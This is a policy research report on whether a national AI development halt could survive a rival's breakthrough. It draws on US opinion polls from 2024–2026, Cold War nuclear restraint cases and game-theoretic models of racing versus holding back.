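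The AI Policy Institute found that an even larger majority, 82 per cent, agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Survey researchers treat such results with caution because some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. The institute's 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, described by TIME, also worded the cautious option favourably. It asked people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, and moving as fast as possible to be first. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, said the polling showed that people did not see stopping AI development as an option.

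None of the halt questions in the table mentioned a rival. If news of a Chinese breakthrough lowered support by the 16 points seen in the two earlier polls, support for safety rules in Gallup's poll would fall from 80 to 64 per cent, and support for the temporary ban would fall from 63 to 47 per cent, even though the only alternative was no regulation. This is a rough guess, since nobody knows whether a real shock would have the same effect on every policy.

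Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which people are told that their country halted AI development and a rival then overtook it. Such an experiment would need to vary whether the rival had signed the agreement and whether the news came from a public release or an intelligence report. It would also need to include an option between keeping the halt and abandoning it, because the polls above show that a middle option can strongly change the result. Researchers could question the same people again some weeks later to see whether the effect had faded.

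### Opinion around the release of Kimi K3

The poll closest to a real shock ran from 25 to 27 July 2026, nine to eleven days after Moonshot released K3. In that poll, conducted for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult US citizens about the pace of AI. 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. If K3 had convinced many Americans that their country needed to speed up, more than 2 per cent would probably have answered "too slowly", although the question was about AI in general, not American AI.

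By early October the figures were 71 and 1 per cent in a similar Economist poll listed by Hendrix. That poll covered registered voters rather than all adult citizens, which may explain part of the rise. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found in October that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less.

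These surveys cannot separate the effect of K3 from that of the July break-ins. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey, each of about 1,300 people. The second round ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending three days after K3 came out, so it probably caught very little of the reaction. The centre's 2026 findings show that 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

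There is even less evidence about R1's effect on public opinion. RAND, Gallup and Change Research all began asking their questions at least a month after its release, and none has published answers to the same questions from before January 2025. Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults again in June 2026, but the highlights in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover AI use, trust and job training.

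Surveys from 2026 suggest that Democrats and Republicans are moving apart on AI. In June the AI Policy Institute found them within about six points of each other on most of its main safety questions. In the July YouGov poll, 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82 and 59 per cent. CBS found in September that 68 per cent of Democrats but only 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

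President Trump had rejected a slowdown that month, citing competition with China, and Democrats were attacking the administration's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign. Republicans may have been following their president, although the poll questions differed and Republican concern did not fall in the YouGov polls. If they were following him, a president could persuade many of the party's voters after a shock that a halt had to end, but might also be able to keep their support for the halt by defending it.

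### How much voters care

Politicians do not have to follow a majority that rarely votes on the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues people cared about. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. The result is more believable because Bores would have preferred to show that AI was a major issue.

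When pollsters ask only about AI, respondents still give competition a lower priority than control. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half said this about competing with China. In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported the same order in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a group of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection from AI.

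AP-NORC also found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A government that kept a halt after a rival's breakthrough would therefore start with a sympathetic public, but many of those people would doubt its judgment and few would rank AI among their top concerns. In the first weeks, the pressure to resume would probably come mainly from companies, officials and members of Congress, much as it did after Sputnik, when polls found the public calmer than Washington. Voters might matter more later, if the government had to defend the halt during an election campaign while the rival's products kept improving.

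## Which nuclear restraints survived a rival's sudden advance?

The closest precedents for an AI halt under pressure come from nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States chose to pursue the hydrogen bomb rather than renounce it. In 1961, the United States ended its suspension of nuclear tests within a week of the Soviet Union announcing that it would resume testing. But the United States kept its existing limits when China tested a bomb in 1964, and later sought stricter ones for all countries. South Korea has built no nuclear weapons despite six North Korean tests.

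### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Harry S. Truman announced the news on 23 September. American physicists had known since 1942 that it might be possible to build a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite heavy forms of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, was working on it slowly and expected to have one by about 1958. No treaty or promise prevented the United States from building one, so the restraint in this case was a proposal, which people made in response to the Soviet test.

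Lewis Strauss, one of the agency's five commissioners, wanted a much faster programme. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) took credit for starting the debate with a memorandum to the other commissioners after Truman's announcement. The commissioners asked their scientific advisers for an opinion.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October with one member absent. All eight present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. They thought it had a better than even chance of working within five years, but they objected that its power would have no upper limit and that using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. They recommended that the government look into producing more material for atomic bombs and develop smaller ones for the battlefield.

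The advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted it to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used such a weapon, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

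The commissioners were divided too. David Lilienthal, their chairman, sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal and two others recommended against the weapon. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to secretly approach the Soviet Union about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

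The fullest demand for the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, came from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy. In his letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he accused the advisers of contradicting themselves. He argued that if the Super would add nothing to the atomic bomb, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a wholly new kind of weapon, it could not lack military value. He calculated that destroying 1,000 square miles would take one Super or about 143 atomic bombs.

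The contradiction is less clear than McMahon suggested. A weapon can be uniquely terrible for civilians and still add little to deterrence. McMahon himself acknowledged that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, though he listed many other targets. Lee DuBridge, one of the six advisers against any Super, estimated in December that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. He reckoned each Super would use the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. It would still be two or three times as efficient for the area destroyed, according to *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein's (1989) history of the decision.

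McMahon also rejected relying on detection. He had heard that distant instruments would not register the special materials in a hydrogen bomb, but this was wrong, because American analysts identified fusion in the debris of a Soviet test in August 1953. His stronger objection was that knowing the Soviet Union was about to succeed would be little use if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

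On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that other countries would not be prevented from building the bomb if the United States decided not to. The six advisers thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example. But Stalin would probably have gone ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

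#### Seven minutes with the president

The dispute became public on 18 November, when the Washington Post reported it after a senator let the secret slip on television. Truman ordered officials and scientific advisers to keep quiet. Senators and scientists outside the government could still campaign for the bomb, but its best-informed opponents could not reply. McMahon warned Truman privately that a Democrat on the committee was threatening to speak out on the floor of Congress unless the president approved the project.

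Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a recommendation. Johnson favoured building the hydrogen bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson had the deciding vote. After hearing Oppenheimer's case, Acheson asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. He was also under attack for "losing" China to the communists, and Galison and Bernstein suggest he may not have wanted to be accused of leaving the country weak.

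On 31 January 1950 the three men, Lilienthal reluctantly, recommended going ahead at least as far as a test. Johnson said that "the heat was on in the Congress". They took their report to Truman the same day, and he approved it in a seven-minute meeting, 130 days after he had announced the Soviet test.

In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a private letter to Lilienthal, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. The commission and the Defense Department would then jointly decide how large and fast the effort should be. This fell short of the crash programme McMahon wanted. But two days later British police arrested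 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and spied for the Soviet Union. In early March, according to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

Several opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat, but a Gallup poll taken around the time of the announcement only partly supports them. Americans favoured the bomb by 73 to 18 per cent, so an open debate would have had to change many minds. Yet about half also wanted the government to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding, much as Strauss and Dean had suggested. Truman did not seek an agreement first, and Galison and Bernstein consider his decision virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, his worry about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson.

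The scientists' support for restraint was also less steady than the October vote suggests. Oppenheimer, Fermi and James Conant, another of the six, had all supported work on the Super earlier in the 1940s. By late January, Smyth and the other commissioner who had voted with Lilienthal were wavering. Fermi thought the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did.

### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

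The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Fallout from these tests led to calls for a ban. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November and then stopped as well.

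Eisenhower made this offer less than a year after Sputnik, and the crisis even helped a little. It had led him to bring his science advisers closer, and they told him that a ban would probably preserve an American lead in warheads. A shock can therefore give influence to people who favour restraint, if a leader seeks expert advice.

The nuclear testing moratorium was fragile because nobody had signed an agreement and no inspectors checked compliance. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first and never resumed it.

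Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed polls on nuclear testing from 1945 to 1963 and found that Americans usually opposed stopping their country's tests alone but supported an agreement under which the Soviet Union would stop too. Graham found only one survey with a majority against American tests. In that poll, taken in Minnesota in March 1960 during the moratorium, 51 per cent thought it a poor idea to resume testing that year and 28 per cent thought it a good one.

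By the summer of 1961, majorities in both a national and a Minnesota poll favoured resuming nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had not yet broken the moratorium, so its tests cannot explain the change in opinion. The pollsters reminded respondents that years of talks had failed to produce a treaty, which may have made respondents less patient. Few people had strong feelings about testing. When pollsters asked in 1959 for the country's most important problem, no more than 3 per cent named it.

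#### Kennedy resumes in stages

On 30 August 1961, two and a half weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on 1 September and set off 45 explosions in 65 days. Soviet scientists must have been preparing for months while the diplomats were still talking in Geneva.

Members of Congress immediately demanded American tests. President John F. Kennedy met congressional leaders on 31 August, and the White House (1961) accused the Soviet Union of "atomic blackmail" but said it was confident in the existing American stockpile. It also announced that the American negotiator was coming home from Geneva. On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban all tests in the atmosphere, where they caused fallout, and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, until 9 September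 to accept.

On 5 September 1961, after another Soviet test, Kennedy announced that the United States would resume underground testing. He left open the offer to end tests that caused fallout but said he had "no other choice" about resuming. He gave a more political reason in a letter to Macmillan the same day, writing that the gravest danger was "that we may seem less determined than Khrushchev" (Kennedy 1961, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). He did not tell Macmillan that the United States urgently needed the tests. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the secretary of state that the announcement was already on its way before he could get control of it.

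The moratorium ended six days after the Soviet announcement, and the United States held its first test ten days after that. In Minnesota, 89 per cent approved.

Atmospheric tests took much longer to resume. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, saw no critical need for them. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he cited an expert panel that thought underground tests would be more difficult and costly in some cases but would not seriously limit weapons development. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed. According to the State Department, he recommended on 22 November that the United States conduct at least 27 atmospheric explosions the following spring, saying that Soviet advances had made progress more urgent. Some officials also feared that the Soviet Union could prepare a second surprise series while the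 United States held back.

Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November 1961 but put off the final decision until March 1962. He still offered to cancel the tests if the Soviet Union signed a treaty with inspections. Testing began on 25 April, nearly eight months after the shock. Graham describes national polls in which slightly more people opposed atmospheric tests than supported them in November, but more than 60 per cent supported them by March. In Iowa the change was smaller. Support rose from 55 to 61 per cent by April, and opposition fell from 32 to 23 per cent.

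The delay seems to have helped American diplomacy. In *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, a State Department official reported that allies accepted the reasons for the tests and that India, Egypt and Indonesia had reacted more mildly than expected. He gave several explanations, including that the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium first and that Kennedy had been visibly reluctant to test.

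#### The treaty of 1963

A stronger restraint followed less than two years after the moratorium collapsed. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests, so the three countries did not have to settle the dispute over inspections that had blocked a complete ban. They could already detect most other tests from a distance.

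Just before the final negotiations, Harris (1963) found in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* that 73 per cent supported an agreement and only 17 per cent opposed one. In the same survey, 82 per cent approved of Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume testing, so at least 55 per cent must have supported both the agreement and the decision to resume. As Graham's two questions would suggest, people wanted the United States to match Soviet tests and both countries to stop testing.

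In between, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and each country had completed a large series of tests. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved it 80 to 19. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, and most American nuclear tests took place after it.

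### China's first bomb, 1964

China refused to sign the test ban and exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Like the MIRI draft, the test ban lets a party leave over "extraordinary events"; it requires three months' notice. American negotiators had wanted this clause largely because they expected a Chinese test, but President Lyndon Johnson did not use it when the test came.

The explosion was alarming but hardly a surprise. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had warned publicly on 29 September that it might come soon, although American intelligence had thought a test more likely after the end of the year. Officials had discussed attacking Chinese nuclear sites, but in September Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. On the day of the test, Johnson said people should not overestimate its military significance. Two days later he promised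 countries without nuclear weapons strong American support against nuclear blackmail.

The most serious pressure to loosen restraint concerned other countries' weapons. If China had the bomb, Japan and India might want it too. Some officials, including Rusk, wondered whether the United States should always oppose their getting it, since an Indian or Japanese bomb might balance the Chinese one. On 1 November Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a committee on the problem.

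The committee reported on 21 January 1965, 97 days after the Chinese test. Its members considered but rejected letting some friendly countries acquire nuclear weapons, arguing that each new nuclear state would make the next more likely and reduce American influence. They wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a complete test ban, nuclear-free zones and more pressure on allies. They thought the United States would have to accept limits on its own arsenal to persuade others.

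Johnson did not act on the report straight away. Rusk disliked it, and Johnson kept it secret. The government was still discussing a shared nuclear fleet for its European allies, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving West Germany the bomb. The two countries could not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until Johnson let that plan drop. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Historians disagree about how much the committee contributed. The Chinese test clearly made the spread of nuclear weapons more urgent in Washington, but Johnson took more than a year to make a treaty a priority.

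Some responses to China's nuclear tests were less restrained. In September 1967, three months after China tested a hydrogen bomb, the American government announced a missile defence system meant mainly to stop a Chinese attack. Congress and the Joint Chiefs had long demanded such defences. India's government allowed its scientists to begin studying nuclear explosives soon after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and India exploded a device in 1974. The same shock strengthened restraint in the United States but weakened it in India, which had lost a war to China in 1962 and had no nuclear ally.

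American leaders could stay calm at little risk. The United States had some 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1964, and China had just tested its first. Johnson was also campaigning as the safer choice on nuclear weapons, with the election less than three weeks away. If China had suddenly overtaken the United States, the Gilpatric Committee might well have given different advice.

### South Korea since 2006

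South Korea has lived with a much more direct threat. In the 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, it secretly tried to develop nuclear weapons but gave up under American pressure. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. In a joint declaration that took effect in 1992, the two Koreas promised not to test, make or possess nuclear weapons, or to have plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

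North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. It had carried out five more tests by September 2017, the last far more powerful than the others. By then it had also tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Those missiles gave South Koreans a new reason to doubt that an American president would defend Seoul if it meant risking an American city.

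A majority of South Koreans have favoured having their own nuclear weapons for most of this time. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 56 per cent in favour in 2010, about two-thirds after North Korea's third nuclear test in 2013, and 76 per cent in 2025. A December 2021 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 per cent in favour. When asked to choose between a South Korean arsenal and American weapons based in the country, about two-thirds preferred their own and only 9 per cent preferred the American ones.

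This support is weaker than it looks. In 2023 KINU, a research institute funded by the South Korean government, found 60 per cent in favour, but well under half once interviewers mentioned a likely consequence such as economic sanctions or a break with the United States. South Korea depends on trade and imports fuel for its nuclear power stations, so sanctions could do it great harm. Support is also lower among specialists. In a 2024 survey of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders, CSIS found only 34 per cent in favour.

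These polls are a problem for Graham's conclusion, drawn from American arms control, that opinion in the 70 to 79 per cent range practically forces a government to act. South Korean support has been at about that level for several years without leading to a weapons programme. Graham was not writing about South Korea, and in his American cases no foreign protector could object. But it seems that leaders can resist a large majority for a long time if doing what it wants would have serious drawbacks and people know it.

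The recent president who came closest to giving way was Yoon Suk Yeol, who said in January 2023 that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew worse. His office soon played this down. In April, Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which set up regular talks on how the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. In return, Yoon restated South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American submarine able to carry nuclear missiles visited Busan that July. Talk of an independent bomb therefore won Yoon concessions from the United States, which gives South Korean politicians a reason to raise the idea even if they do not want a bomb.

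Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 and promised to respect the treaty. That autumn, President Donald Trump agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines, and the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons in 2026, but with its own enrichment or reprocessing plants it could build them faster if it decided to.

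### What differed between the four cases

| | Hydrogen bomb | Test moratorium | China's test | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | A proposal to renounce the weapon | An informal suspension of tests | The 1963 test ban; opposition to more nuclear states | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1992 declaration |
| Had the rival accepted it? | No | Yes, then broke it | No | Yes, then left the treaty and broke the declaration |
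| Protection by an ally | None | None that mattered | None needed | The American nuclear guarantee |
| Another response | More atomic bombs | Underground tests | Guarantees to allies; later, missile defence | Closer nuclear planning with the United States; its own non-nuclear missiles |
| Leader's own commitment | Truman leaned towards building | Kennedy wanted a ban but feared looking weak | Johnson was cautious at first, stronger later | Recent presidents mostly committed; Yoon wavered |
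| Time from shock to decision | 130 days | 6 days for underground tests, about 6 months for atmospheric ones | 97 days to the committee's report, over a year to a firm policy | No decision to build in 20 years |
| Result | Rejected | Ended; a partial ban followed | Kept and extended | Kept |

A restraint can survive a rival's breach, as South Korea showed by keeping its promise after North Korea had broken the same one. But a breach makes a restraint much easier to end. Kennedy could blame the Soviet Union, and nearly everyone at home and most friendly governments accepted this. Truman had no broken promise to point to, which may be why half of the public wanted him to try for an agreement first.

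In all four cases, governments could respond without breaking the restraint, but some broke it anyway. Truman approved more production of atomic bombs in October 1949, then approved the hydrogen bomb three months later. Underground tests let Kennedy look firm at once while he considered atmospheric tests, but he resumed those too. An alternative seems to work best when it addresses the fear behind the demand to abandon restraint. American guarantees do this fairly well for South Koreans who fear a North Korean attack, but more atomic bombs did little to reassure Americans who feared that only Stalin would have hydrogen bombs.

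The United States protects South Korea and could punish it for building a bomb by withdrawing its troops or backing sanctions. No other country had that kind of leverage over the United States in 1950 or 1961, and none would have it over the United States or China in an AI halt.

It is hard to judge how much the leaders' own commitment mattered. Johnson and most South Korean presidents supported restraint, but restraint was also easier in their situations. Kennedy may have cared more about a test ban than Johnson did about the spread of nuclear weapons in 1964, yet he gave way within days. His commitment shows more clearly in his later decisions to delay atmospheric tests and keep working for a treaty.

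The table omits the rival's strength, which may be the most important difference between the cases. The United States abandoned or rejected restraint both times its one equal competitor made the advance. Restraint survived when the rival was far weaker than the United States, which was either deciding whether to keep the restraint or protecting the country that was. If this explanation is right, a Chinese breakthrough during an American AI halt would be more like 1949 or 1961 than 1964.

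The four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often restraint survives, and other choices would give a different impression. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 May 1998, 17 days after India began a series of tests, despite American offers of aid and threats of sanctions. Japan has not built nuclear weapons, although its neighbours China and North Korea have them. The four cases are also not independent. Three concern the same government within 15 years, and the people who wrote the 1963 treaty had learned from the failure of the moratorium.

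Nuclear tests are also much easier to detect than progress in AI. An explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive dust, which alerted the United States to the Soviet bomb in 1949. Oppenheimer's committee thought nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, so a country that built one secretly would have to reveal it before relying on it. But an AI developer can test a new model inside its own building. Until the rival released or used the model, a government that had halted its own work might have only rumours to help it decide whether the halt still made sense.

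## When would resuming development after a shock serve a halting state's own interest?

A government might end an AI halt for partly political reasons, as Kennedy did with the test moratorium, but it might also be right to resume. For a government that cares only about its own country's survival, independence and prosperity, resuming makes sense if the danger from a rival's superintelligence is greater than the extra danger from a race.

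### The case for resuming

If superintelligence let one country disarm all the others, a state that stayed halted while a rival built it could permanently lose its independence. Halting might not make the state safer either, because it would suffer along with everyone else if the rival lost control of its AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes this reasoning, summarizes it as "if we don't build it, then they will".

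Some people also think that racing can help safety. They argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may soon use such models to do the research, so slowing AI down would also slow safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before criticising it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety at the most dangerous stage.

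Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's argument that a leading country could use its lead to slow down for safety. The country would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and its government would have to care enough about safety to slow down. The argument is weaker still after a shock, because a state that has halted and then fallen behind has no lead to use.

### The case for holding

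A race makes loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, it would also endanger that country. AI could give such an advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up or intervene, which would also leave people the least time to learn to control it. A system able to defeat foreign armies would be just as dangerous to its own country if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts and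 legislature.

They also expect a race to raise the risk of war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres before it lost the ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and few would attack a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

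These are good reasons for two countries to avoid a race, but they do not settle what one country should do when the other is already going ahead. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a superintelligence built by China would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own, whether or not China controlled it, the United States should build.

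### Putting numbers on the choice

A slightly fuller example, with invented numbers, shows what the decision depends on. Loss of control harms the state by 100 units, and a rival's controlled superintelligence harms it by 60. The state suffers no harm if nobody builds superintelligence, or if the state builds it and keeps control. The example assumes that the rival could finish before other countries managed to stop it.

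If the state maintains its halt and the rival succeeds, control fails 30 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. The expected loss from maintaining the halt is 72 multiplied by the rival's chance of success.

If the state resumes, there is a 60 per cent chance that someone succeeds. Control fails in 40 per cent of those cases because both sides are hurrying, and the rival comes first in 30 per cent of the cases where control holds. The expected loss is 0.6 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 60), or about 30.5.

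Holding is therefore better as long as the rival's chance of success is below 30.5 ÷ 72, or about 42 per cent. The table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Expected cost of resuming | Holding is better if the rival's chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30.5 | 42% |
| Control fails 60% of the time in a race | 40.3 | 56% |
| Control fails only 30% of the time in a race | 25.6 | 36% |
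| The state's own controlled superintelligence brings a benefit of 20 | 25.4 | 35% |
| The rival, working alone, loses control 60% of the time | 30.5 | 36% |

Much of the case for holding depends on the assumption that resuming raises the chance that someone builds superintelligence, because two countries are trying instead of one. At the 42 per cent threshold, resuming raises that chance from 42 to 60 per cent. If the rival were certain to succeed whatever the state did, the state's loss would be 50.8 if it resumed and 72 if it held. Holding would then be the better choice only if control failed more than about 66 per cent of the time in a race, which is more than twice as often as when the rival works alone.

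### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

The strongest formal argument for racing takes that certainty for granted. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that are about to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a fixed cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the winner gains *V*. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe costing *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

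- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, a country does better by deploying first once the prize is worth more than 20, but its expected result is negative until the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the upper limit rises to 1,020 but the lower one stays at 20, so the greater danger makes the race more irrational for everyone without giving either country a reason to stop.

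The danger can even lead a country to speed up if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Its incentive to go first grows by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of deploying safely. If *D* is 100 and the country puts its own chance at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, it gains an extra 10 from going first. Both countries can believe they are the more careful one, so both may hurry to prevent a less safe deployment by the other.

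Tan's result is sound if the rival is about to deploy anyway and is as likely to fail as the state would be. A halting state would seldom be in that position. After most shocks the rival would still be some way from superintelligence and might never reach it, and a race would leave both sides less time for safety work. If holding to the halt lowers either the chance that someone deploys or the chance that control fails, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. Tan does assume that more research time makes AI safer, but compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same moment, which leaves out the time that holding to the halt might gain.

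Tan also expects smaller disasters to have no deterrent effect. The companies' brief training pauses in the summer of 2026 are slight evidence against this, though no government ordered them.

### Models in which restraint can pay

Supporters of racing often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), works out when that description fits. In its model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and acceleration by either creates a shared risk. If the expected gain from accelerating against a slower rival exceeds the expected harm from that risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater, it can be stable for both countries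 to develop at the normal pace.

In every version of their game, though, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. This follows from their acknowledged assumption that one accelerating country creates the full risk, so a second adds nothing. They suggest that later models could make the risk grow when both accelerate. Root (2026) includes accumulating risks in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

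Katzke and Futerman and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if the other is restrained but prefers to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher is better:

| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 5 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 |
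| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. With the second, the chance must be more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so these fractions are illustrative. But that order still gives a halting state a reason to resume if a shock shows that its rival is definitely racing, because in both sets resuming then scores 1 and holding back scores 0.

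Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They consider this case unrealistic, partly because holding back makes a rival less likely to race. That argument is good before a race begins but weaker once the rival has ignored a halt and made a breakthrough. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which could reverse the order of the last two rows and make holding back alone better than a race.

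They also argue that the winner of a race might not dominate anyone. The advantage may depend on being far ahead, and a country slightly behind could steal the leader's models, copy them or sabotage its data centres. This would reduce the loss of 60 in the example above. The argument is less reassuring for a state that has halted, because by their own account a country that might not dominate a competitor one step behind could dominate one fifteen steps behind, and a long halt could leave a gap that large.

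#### A pausing country that can still win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad loss of control must be before a country gains by pausing. In their model, each of two countries either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. The better choice depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

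Depending on these, both countries pause, both race, each pauses only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the other tries to overtake it. The last case is closest to a halt that a determined rival has not joined.

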